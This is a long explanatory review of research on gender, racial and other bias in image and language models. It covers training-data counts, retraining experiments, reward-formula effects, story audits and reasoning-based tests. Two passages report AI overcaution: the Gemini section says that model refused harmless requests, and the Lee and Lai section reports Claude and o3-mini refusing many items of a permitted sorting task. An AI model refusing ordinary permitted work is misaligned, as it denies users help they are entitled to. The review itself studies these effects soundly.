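To label the boxes, the researchers had three AI models classify perceived gender and race in a sample, then trained classifiers mainly on the cases where all three agreed. In a check of 648 images, the gender classifier never labeled a man as a woman or a woman as a man, although it sometimes assigned a gender where human annotators saw no clear cue. Race was harder to classify. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the annotators was 0.64, close to the two annotators' 0.65 agreement with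 each other, so the race labels are about as reliable as one person's impression.

Men appeared in 42 percent of the boxes and women in 35 percent. White people appeared in about 28 percent, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. Race was unclear in more than half of the boxes.

The researchers then took the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and computed how far each group's share differed from its usual share:

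relative change = (share among crime-word images − overall share) / overall share

In pictures whose captions contained a crime word, men's share was 57 percent higher than usual and Black people's was 51 percent higher. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher, about three times its usual size. The shares of Latino, South Asian and Southeast Asian people were 13 to 20 percent higher, while those of white and East Asian people were 22 percent lower. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim or a lawyer, so these figures do not show that the captions call anyone a criminal. But a model that learns to match words with pictures can still learn to associate the overrepresented groups with crime.

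To see whether gender associations reached the models, Girrbach and colleagues tested more than 2,000 words for social roles. For each word, they compared women's share of the matching images, leaving out images that showed both men and women, with a measure of the model's bias. CLIP turns both words and images into lists of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, so for CLIP the measure was

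model bias = (average similarity to images of women − average similarity to images of men) / standard deviation across all the images

A positive value means the word lies closer to images of women. For Stable Diffusion, the measure was the share of images that showed women, out of about 100 usable images generated per word.

For CLIP, a straight line through these figures accounted for 57, 64 and 71 percent of the variation on the three image collections used for testing. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it accounted for 63 and 64 percent. Curved lines added only one to three percentage points.

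The researchers attribute the remainder to indirect links, nonlinear effects or amplification by the model. Some of it must also come from how bias was measured, since changing the test images alone moved the CLIP figure by 14 points. The fit was weaker for a second word list with more adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people.

These results concern image models, which may not behave like a chatbot. They are also predictive rather than experimental, since nobody changed the images and retrained the models. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of a larger collection, LAION-5B, so the counts only approximate its training data. The crime-word figures have no matching measurement from the models, and for race, the comparison with the models was inconclusive.

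### Where disease counts and models differ

The evidence from text is less clear-cut. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) studied the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English corpus, and two families of models trained only on it, Pythia and Mamba. They counted how often each of 89 diseases appeared in the corpus within 250 word pieces of terms for six racial groups and three genders. For each disease and group, they wrote ten versions of a sentence stating that, in America, people with the disease are usually from that group. They then ranked the groups by the average score each model gave the sentences.

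The corpus and model rankings matched best for the groups mentioned least in the corpus, and often differed for the others. Pacific Islanders came last in both rankings, and non-binary people never came first in either. White people were the most mentioned racial group in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models ranked both Black and white people highly, and agreement on the top group was generally poor. Indigenous people were second from last in the corpus for 86 diseases, but the models almost always put Hispanic people second from last. The match was no better for diseases mentioned often in the corpus.

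Chen, Gallifant and colleagues state in their introduction that the differences in the data align with the models' scores regardless of model size. Their detailed results support a much weaker claim, mainly about gender.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that the count and the sentence measure different things. Maximum likelihood training fits how often each word comes next in a particular context, such as "patients are usually". A count of every "white" within 250 word pieces includes white blood cells, which the researchers could not filter out at this scale. The count would also treat a passage about a white doctor as one about white patients.

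Neither ranking closely matches who actually gets ill. For the 15 diseases with usable official American figures, the correlation between the models' rankings and real prevalence was close to zero. Pythia's and Mamba's rankings were usually closer to the corpus than to real prevalence. Among the models tested that were trained on other data, including Llama 3 and Mistral, none had a correlation with real prevalence above 0.35, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Llama and Mistral models favoured women when the sentences were in Chinese and men when they were in French. This is another case where context changes the default, though the researchers have no good explanation for it.

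Hansen and colleagues counted mentions of 18 diseases in another corpus, RedPajama, and compared the counts with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to invent a case of each disease. Only 8 percent of disease mentions had a racial term within a 100-word window. Of those terms, 46 percent referred to Black people and 38 percent to white people. The Pile counts had the opposite order, so such figures may depend heavily on the corpus and keyword list.

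In some cases GPT-4 exaggerated a pattern in the RedPajama corpus. RedPajama somewhat over-represented Black people with hypertension relative to real prevalence, and GPT-4 over-represented them far more. But GPT-4 also over-represented Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom RedPajama under-represented. The researchers call their evidence "mixed" on whether frequency in the training data is the main cause of the outputs. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training corpus, so some of the mismatch may come from using RedPajama in its place.

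### From Dolma to OLMo

Occupations allow a fairer test, because Thaler and colleagues could search Dolma, the corpus OLMo 7B was trained on. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. They then gave the model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the doctor", and collected 50 responses for each combination of opening, occupation and sampling setting.

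Women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's text than in the Dolma corpus. The gap was 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, 14.1 points in installation and repair, and 12.6 points among healthcare practitioners. In cleaning jobs, women's share was 2.7 points higher in the model's text. Men already predominated in most occupations in Dolma, so the overall drop in women's share mostly amplifies an existing bias.

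Part of the 8.5 points could come from the researchers' decision to discard any response that mentioned both men and women, which can widen a gap on its own. Suppose every response mentions two people, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of being a woman. Then 49 percent of responses contain only men, 9 percent contain only women and 42 percent contain both. Discarding the mixed responses reduces women's share to 9/58, or 15.5 percent, without any amplification by the model.

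Real responses would show a smaller effect, because most of their gendered words probably refer to the same person. But even a fraction of that 14.5-point drop would be large compared with 8.5 points. The measure for Dolma appears to count individual words instead, so the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

### How much amplification is real

Seshadri and colleagues looked for a related mismatch in Stable Diffusion. They chose 62 occupations, generated 500 images of each with each of four prompts, and compared them with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images, then

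amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25 percent of the training images of engineers and 10 percent of the generated ones, so the distance from an even split grew by 15 points, from 25 to 40. The average increase across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But people write captions differently from prompts. About 60 percent of the captions stated a gender, often because that gender was unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones. Women were 40 percent of the engineers whose captions stated a gender, but only 10 percent of those whose captions did not. The researchers' prompts never stated a gender, and exactly 10 percent of the engineers the model generated were women. The model seems to have reproduced the gender ratio found with the captions that most resembled the prompts.

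The researchers repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts. They also used the captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that state no gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Closest in wording and no stated gender | 4.35 points |
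| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Captions used as prompts, no stated gender | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 figure is too favourable to the model. Most captions state a gender, and the generated images matched it 98 percent of the time, so there was little room for amplification. The 2.05 points for captions without a stated gender are a better guide. About two thirds of the original amplification disappeared with matched captions, and most of the rest disappeared when prompts and captions were identical. Some amplification still appears to be real, because it remained statistically different from zero for two of the four prompts after the closest matching.

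A user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. But the finding affects what a developer should fix, because balancing all the training images of engineers would not necessarily balance the ones with plain captions.

The same problem probably affects text. People write "a female engineer" more readily than "a male engineer", and Thaler and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to sentences that resembled their prompts. Their 8.5 points are therefore better read as an upper estimate of what OLMo itself added.

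### Changing the data

Only a few researchers have changed the training data and retrained a model. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) provided an early example in *Pythia*, which introduced a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. For four of the models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they returned to a late snapshot and repeated the last 7 percent of pretraining with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They also repeated the last 21 percent this way for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

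The researchers used two tests. WinoBias has sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model must choose which worker the pronoun refers to. Stereotyped choices became less common in models of every size, and the largest model came to favour answers that contradicted the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. Bias fell on this test too, most clearly in the larger models, but the scores fluctuated so much during training that the researchers questioned the test's reliability. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

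The intervention was crude because it made the pronouns feminine for nurses as well as for engineers. It tested whether a model responds to a large increase in feminine pronouns, not whether balanced data produces a balanced model. It did show that a small part of the training text can outweigh much of the text before it, at least when that part comes last.

The newer pronoun experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues is more precise because they changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned the affected professions, and always against the stereotype. They also repeated each run three times, because identical data can produce slightly different models. But they changed every pronoun of the targeted gender in a document, whether or not it referred to the worker. The experiment therefore shows that pronouns near a profession affect the bias, but not that the model learned the bias from sentences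 about the worker.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* covers all of pretraining, but with a much smaller corpus. Although its builders chose text suited to children, the corpus had a higher rate of toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train BERT, a widely used older model. The ranking of ethnic groups by frequency was broadly similar in the two. Both findings make the corpus a more plausible substitute for ordinary training text, though it mentioned Black people and Muslims much less.

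Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with 25 mixtures of pretraining data and 10 random starting points. Bias emerged very early in pretraining, and its overall level then stayed stable through the later stages, though some types shifted slightly. However, the Pythia experiment changed the bias in the last 7 percent of pretraining, so bias that emerges early is not necessarily permanent. It probably stays stable because the text keeps repeating the same patterns.

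The pronoun experiments changed data early in pretraining, late in pretraining or throughout it, and gender bias fell each time. This is good evidence that the data affects the bias. Pronouns are easier to change in a text than race, religion or age, which may be why all of these experiments concern gender. Experiments that retrain models on partisan or state media concern opinions instead.

### Whether more data or larger models reduce bias

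More text from the same sources is unlikely to reduce an imbalance. An observed frequency of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points with 100 passages and less than 1 point with 10,000. The larger corpus gives the model a more precise estimate of the same imbalance, and only a different mix of text moves that estimate towards 50 percent. This is consistent with the BabyLM experiment, in which random duplicates reduced bias only a little. Girrbach and colleagues even cite two audits in which a larger web collection, the two-billion-image successor to LAION-400M, led to more bias.

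A larger model could be more biased than a smaller one, because it fits the stereotypes in its corpus more closely, or less biased, because it can make better use of the rest of the sentence and rely less on a crude cue such as gender. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) found signs of both in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BERT, which learns by filling in missing words, on Common Crawl text, on Wikipedia and on a mixture of the two.

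Larger models trained on Common Crawl described demographic groups more negatively, while larger models trained on Wikipedia showed stronger gender stereotypes. These patterns matched differences in the training text, where Common Crawl was more negative about the groups and Wikipedia's articles on occupations had more male pronouns.

The researchers then trained the same models further to detect toxic comments. Larger models generally showed smaller differences between groups in how often they wrongly flagged harmless sentences, whichever text they were first trained on. Models of every size still associated terms such as "gay" with toxicity, which the researchers attribute to the examples used in the later training. The largest model had only 110 million parameters, so these trends may not hold for larger ones.

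Pythia allows a cleaner comparison over a wider range, because its models differ in size but not in data. The results depend on the test. Biderman and colleagues found more bias in the larger models on CrowS-Pairs, but read their WinoBias results as showing less. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) used sentences without words that lean towards either gender and measured how often a model had no marked preference between "he" and "she". The score was 27 percent for the smallest Pythia model, 12 percent at 410 million parameters, 23 percent at 2.8 billion and 20 percent for the largest, at 12 billion. The scores show no steady trend with size, and every model had a clear preference in most sentences, despite little basis for one in the wording.

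Chen, Gallifant and colleagues found that the gender rankings of larger Pythia and Mamba models generally followed the disease counts less closely. This seems to conflict with the idea that larger models simply copy their data more faithfully, but larger models may also learn from finer distinctions than a 250-piece window can capture.

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared how often several families of models produced toxic or negative text about many demographic subgroups. Their bias score is the percentage of subgroups for which they could not rule out that the model's rate of such text was higher than its overall rate, so a lower score is better.

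| Family | Smallest model | Score | Largest model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 69.2 | 1.5 billion | 67.3 |
| BLOOM | 559 million | 65.2 | 7.1 billion | 64.2 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 79.5 | 175 billion | 83.3 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 3 billion | 58.0 | 175 billion | 78.4 |

The score changed little with size in GPT-2 and BLOOM and rose slightly in OPT. In BlenderBot 3, it rose sharply, to 79.6, between 3 and 30 billion parameters and then fell slightly. Greater size did not remedy the bias in these models, but they date from 2019 to 2022 and are a weak guide to the largest models of 2026.

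Sampling settings had a larger effect than model size in three of the four families. When Esiobu and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model at a temperature of 0.7 with only the 40 most likely words allowed, it scored 66.7. The same model scored 75.6 at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.9. The lower temperature went with less bias here, although it would increase the share of male doctors in the earlier example. This is probably because a low temperature makes improbable continuations, such as insults, rarer and probable ones, such as "he", more common.

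## How post-training changes, hides or reverses what the data taught

The 70 percent for "he" in the doctor example describes a base model, which few people use. Post-training can make "she" or "they" more likely, or make "he" even more likely. It can also correct the bias in responses to one kind of request but leave it in responses to a similar kind.

### Example answers, ratings and guidelines

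Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but applies it to example answers. If 60 percent of the doctors in those answers are women, the model moves towards 60 percent on similar requests. The examples are few compared with the pretraining text, but they come after it and resemble what users type. Developers often have another model write many of the examples, and that model's skew can pass to the new one.

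A change in the outputs does not show what happened inside the model. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) traced gender and nationality bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 to a small share of the models' internal connections. After fine-tuning on unrelated text, the models were as biased as before, but some of the connections responsible were different. Disabling the connections reduced the bias but also made the models worse at other tasks, such as recognising names.

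Ratings work less directly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number called its reward. The rewards should satisfy

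chance that a rater prefers A to B = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance. The language model then practises writing answers and shifts towards those with higher rewards.

The reward applies to the whole answer, so a model's use of pronouns can change even if no one judged the pronouns. Suppose raters like warm, chatty stories about doctors, and in the model's warm stories the doctor happens to be a woman more often. Training will then make "she" more common, even if no rater cares about the doctor's gender.

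Written guidelines affect this process by specifying what human or AI raters should prefer. Developers can also change the model's answers without further training by putting guidelines in hidden instructions that the model receives with each request.

### The reward formula

A model that only maximised its reward would give the best-rated answer every time. Xiao and colleagues use the example of two answers that raters prefer 51 to 49. The first has a slightly higher reward, so the model would never give the second. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and train for the highest value of

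average reward − β × distance from the old model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short proof of which model does best under this rule. Multiply each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by Z, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the results add up to one. The quantity above turns out to equal β ln Z minus β times the distance between the new model and these target probabilities. Z depends only on the old model and the rewards, so training can only reduce the distance. The distance is zero when the new model matches the target exactly, which gives

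new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

The new probability is thus proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). In the doctor example, the old probabilities are 70 percent for "he" and 30 percent for "she". If "she" has an advantage of 0.85 in reward/β, its weight is multiplied by exp(0.85), or 2.34, and rises from 30 to about 70, so each pronoun gets 50 percent. With an advantage of 2, the factor is 7.39, the weight of "she" rises to 222 against 70 for "he", and "she" gets about 76 percent.

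These sizes are realistic. Gadhia and colleagues found odds ratios of 2.31 and 3.14 for later versions of OLMo 3, which correspond to advantages of 0.84 and 1.14. The larger one would raise "she" from 30 to 57 percent. Not all of OLMo 3's training used rewards, so this conversion describes the size of the shift, not its cause.

The formula also shows how a bias can survive ratings from people who don't share it. If raters like "he" and "she" equally, the rewards are equal and the split stays at 70–30. Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, because the formula still includes the old probability. But when β is small, a slight preference among raters becomes a large one in the model's outputs. The table assumes that the two answers differ only in the pronoun and that training reaches the optimum.

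| Share of ratings that favour "she" | "She" after training, β = 1 | "She" after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% |

The model's split does not match the raters' in either column, except by coincidence. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference almost disappears. Real training usually stops before the optimum, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Xiao and colleagues also tried a penalty that encourages varied answers instead of closeness to the old model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 percent in one small model and 41 percent in another.

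Raters may also widen an imbalance by preferring familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preference is systematic and is a main reason why answers become less varied after post-training. If this preference adds α × ln(old probability) to the reward, the formula raises the old probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, and a 70–30 split in doctors' gender becomes 84.5–15.5, as it would at a temperature of 0.5. This can happen even if no rater has a view about doctors' gender.

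How often this happens is less clear. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as often concentrating probability on a narrow set of preferred answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that training on preferences has reduced variety, but adds that this loss is not guaranteed and that some models are more varied than the human text they should match.

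### Stories about animals

Newer models mostly write about women when the character is a human worker, but they behave quite differently when the character is a bear. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models a line in which a talking animal says where it must go, and asked for up to three sentences to complete it. They used seven animals, four settings (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store) and two or three temperatures for each model. They collected 50 stories for every combination, 23,800 in total. A program then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

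The animal was masculine in 40.6 percent of the stories and feminine in 2.2 percent. Another 38.2 percent used neutral pronouns, nearly always "it", and 19 percent just repeated the animal's name. Finkley and colleagues compared these results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same line. In that survey, 39.9 percent of the characters were masculine and 13.4 percent were feminine.

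| Writer | Neutral or name only | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine stories per feminine story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 3.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | about 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | between 18 and 19 |
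| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% | 3 |

The last two rows are not quite comparable, because every respondent got the river setting. In the models' river stories, 31.6 percent of the animals were masculine and 2.8 percent feminine, a ratio of about 11 to 1, which is still nearly four times the human ratio. The respondents were also all readers of the data journalism site *The Pudding*, and more of them identified as women than as men, so they may not write like the general public. However, the program may have overstated the models' feminine share. In a check of 200 stories, a fifth of those it had labelled feminine were not, so the true share could be even lower than 2.2 percent.

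Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have trained their models to prefer neutral wording as a safeguard against gender bias. They argue that this preference can erase feminine characters while leaving masculine ones in place. But a calculation with the reward formula shows that the preference cannot do that by itself. The calculation is not theirs and uses only their published percentages.

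Suppose a model starts with the respondents' shares and training rewards only neutral stories. The formula multiplies the masculine and feminine shares by exp(0), which is 1, and divides both by the same Z, so both fall but their ratio stays at 3 to 1. A reward/β of 0.78 for neutral stories would raise their share from 46.7 percent to the 65.6 percent in the models' river stories.

| River stories | Neutral or name only | Masculine | Feminine |
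|---|---|---|---|
| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% |
| Calculated, with a reward for neutral wording only | 65.6% | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Six models, measured | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |

The measured feminine share is about a third of the calculated one, so something else must have lowered it. OLMo 3 is the exception. Its stories are 85.3 percent neutral, and the same calculation predicts 11.0 percent masculine and 3.7 percent feminine, close to the measured 11.5 and 3.2.

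The mix of animals could change the overall ratio even if each animal's ratio stayed the same. People make cats feminine more often than other animals, and the models were especially likely to keep cats neutral (88.6 percent of river stories, against 52.7 percent for people). But this can't be the full explanation, because the ratio also differed for bears alone. Respondents wrote roughly four masculine bears for every feminine one, while the models wrote more than 250 for every feminine one, with only 8 feminine bears in 3,400 stories.

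The training corpus may be a better explanation. Finkley and colleagues cite research on twentieth-century children's books in which female human characters became steadily more common but female animals did not. A model trained on such books could start well above 3 to 1, and raters who prefer familiar text could push it further. Finkley and colleagues consider post-training a likely cause because models from the same developer differ so much. Masculine characters appear in 40.2 percent of GPT-4o's stories and 65.2 percent of GPT-5.1's. They acknowledge that different pretraining data could also explain this difference. They tested only finished assistants, so their results cannot separate the two causes, but giving the same line to the base version of OLMo 3 would help.

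They also expected developers to have paid less attention to animals than to doctors and flight attendants, occupations that researchers have tested for years. That fits the contrast with the stories about workers, in which GPT-4o and other models over-represented women. If this explanation is right, post-training teaches a model to handle certain kinds of request rather than to balance gender in general.

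### The Gemini images of February 2024

Developers can also overcorrect for bias. In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people. Within weeks, users were sharing its images of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of non-white American founding fathers. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google brought back pictures of people that August with a newer image model.

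The training images are unlikely to have produced these pictures, since photographs of German soldiers from the 1940s overwhelmingly show white men. Google's intervention overrode the data here, though how it did so is less certain. Users who questioned the chatbot reported that it added ethnic and gender terms to their requests before passing them to the image generator, while Google spoke only of "tuning". In 2022, OpenAI had announced a comparable measure for its image generator DALL·E 2, which applied when a request for a picture of a person mentioned neither race nor gender.

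An instruction to vary everyone's appearance makes sense for a prompt like "a doctor", which leaves the person's race open. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race either, but the date and country largely settle it. A model trained on captioned pictures learns that kind of context, and the instruction overrides it.

### Associations behind polite answers

Raters can reward or penalise only what they notice, so an association can disappear from answers to direct questions and still affect answers to indirect ones.

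The best-known early evidence is a study of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the speakers were like. The newer models mostly chose flattering adjectives when a prompt explicitly mentioned Black people, but much more negative ones when only the dialect hinted at the speaker's race. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had improved the explicit descriptions but not the hidden associations, which widened the gap between them. These models are now old, and the findings may not hold for the assistants of 2026.

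Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for hidden associations inside three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one Llama 3. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. Fuentes and Mueller averaged these lists for expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The difference is a direction from "novice" to "expert". Adding it to the model's internal numbers made its answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them simpler, so the direction affects what the model writes.

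They then asked work questions from 20 professions and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The remark shifted the model's internal state along the expert direction, even when the answers hardly changed. The differences did not always follow familiar stereotypes. The smaller Gemma model placed white and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger one gave high scores to users who were Black, Hispanic or on a low income.

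The evidence for race and gender is weaker than the paper's main argument suggests. One of its captions reports no significant differences between racial or gender groups. In a separate test with 111 résumés, whose names signalled race and gender, neither the hiring rates nor the internal scores differed significantly between groups.

The result for income is clearer. All three models gave simpler answers to users who said they had a low income. Fuentes and Mueller also compared the models with their base versions and found that post-training raised the internal scores and barely changed the order of the groups. But the gap in reading level between high- and low-income users appeared only after post-training, which seems to have added a bias here rather than hidden one. The gap may have arisen because the models had learned to adapt their answers to the user, as they also did for children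 and people without a degree.

### Reasoning length as a measure of bias

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, tested for bias by measuring the length of this reasoning. The idea comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which people press keys to sort words as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when "men" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family", and psychologists treat the delay as a sign of a learned association.

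Lee and Lai told a model to pair men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and then asked which category "Steve" belonged in. In both cases, the instruction supplied the answer. They ran ten such tests, covering race, gender, age, illness, flowers and weapons, and counted the tokens (pieces of text) in the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in all six tests on race and gender, using about 47 to 67 more tokens for the stereotypical pairing. In the tests on flowers, weapons and age, it showed the same pattern as the other models.

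The results for flowers and insects give reason to doubt that longer reasoning measures bias. All five models used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, and nobody would call that prejudice. The test seems to detect any instruction that conflicts with common patterns in text. This is useful evidence that the model has learned those patterns, but it does not show that the model would treat Steve and Sarah differently in a real task.

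A model might produce extra tokens because a pairing is unusual or because its training has made it wary of stereotypes. Claude's reasoning discussed bias in 88 percent of cases, compared with under 4 percent for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read. But this does not explain the reversal, in which Claude's reasoning for race and gender was longer when the instruction followed the association. Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials more often when the instruction went against the association (1,231 times, compared with 441). Lee and Lai found that the content of the reasoning did not readily account for the difference in length.

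The refusals are easier to interpret because they are a visible difference in behaviour. Nearly all of them came from the tests that paired Black or white Americans with pleasant or unpleasant words. Claude refused 21 percent of all requests, and 84 percent of its refusals were of stereotypical pairings. o3-mini refused 6 percent, and 85 percent of its refusals were of pairings that went against the stereotype. Both developers had trained their models to avoid offence, with nearly opposite results. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison because they tend to be long and would have distorted the token counts.

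A different experiment suggests that models' answers can be less biased when they reason more. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models attach one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", to each word in a list about careers and families. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall pattern, and −1 means every choice went against it. They averaged the scores over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

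| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest evidence of a reduction, because Apsel and Jones could turn reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI row compares two models, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no such setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

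Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that are neutral in meaning but often appear near positive or negative words. For example, "cause" often appears near "damage" and "illness", while "restore" appears near "peace" and "health". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any model. If it simply weakened the influence of word patterns, it should have reduced these associations too. Apsel and Jones therefore suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in post-training, which cover race and gender but not the word "cause". They did not examine the reasoning itself, and they caution that the models may only have become better at this test.

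## What audits of model outputs find about gender, race and religion

The result of an audit depends heavily on the task, because post-training corrects some kinds of answer and not others. Researchers mostly use three audit designs.

Open-ended generation, as in the doctor stories, produces text similar to what an ordinary user gets, but it does not show how the model would treat a real job applicant.

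Audits can use paired inputs to test whether a demographic cue affects a model's answers. If the answers differ systematically when only the name on a résumé changes, from "Emily Walker" to "Ryan Allen", the name must be the reason. But a cue rarely has only one meaning. A name can suggest income or citizenship as well as race, and "Mrs." indicates marital status as well as gender.

In a forced choice, both candidates appear in one prompt and the model has to pick one. This reveals preferences too slight to change the scores when candidates are rated separately, but it also exaggerates them. A model that gives "Mr. X" a probability of 51 percent and always writes the most likely answer will pick the man every time, so the result shows the direction of a preference much better than its size.

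### Stereotypes in generated stories

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five models available in 2023, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.0. The prompts mentioned no race or gender. Between 71 and 84 percent of the characters were white, judging by their names, depending on the model and topic. Non-binary characters appeared at about a tenth of their rate in census figures.

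Some prompts asked for a powerful character and a dependent one, such as a star student who helps a struggling classmate. The researchers divided each group's share of the dependent roles by its share of the powerful ones. In stories about work, the median ratio was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for white men. In classroom stories, the star students were usually women and girls, including in maths.

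*StereoTales* covers newer models and ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits, such as being Jewish or having a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model invented everything else in a story of about 200 words. These combinations produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in total. Three language models then extracted the character's age, religion, occupation and other attributes from each story.

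The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. For Jewish characters and finance, for example, they computed

lift = share of Jewish characters who work in finance / share of all characters who work in finance

They kept an association if its lift was at least 2 and it was unlikely to be due to chance. For example, if 6 percent of all characters worked in finance, at least 12 percent of Jewish characters had to work in finance for the association to count. They found 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as the link between old age and retirement.

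A group of 247 people in the UK rated how harmful the associations were, with about eight people rating each one. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with creative work, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 score almost perfectly on BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of bias, but it measures whether a model recognises stereotypes rather than whether it writes them.

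These counts probably miss some stereotypes. Nearly 90 percent of the raters were white, and people in the UK may not recognise a slur that is obvious to a Hindi speaker. The threshold also works badly for common traits. If 60 percent of a model's characters are women, the lift for "woman" cannot exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67, even if every secretary in the stories is a woman. The test could therefore overlook links between women and particular jobs in models that write mostly about women.

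About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages tested. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A link between living in the countryside and being illiterate appeared almost only in languages whose stories were set in developing countries. Other associations, such as the link between poverty and disability, appeared in all ten. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations. Dutch is not closely related to the other two, so a shared region may matter more than a shared language family.

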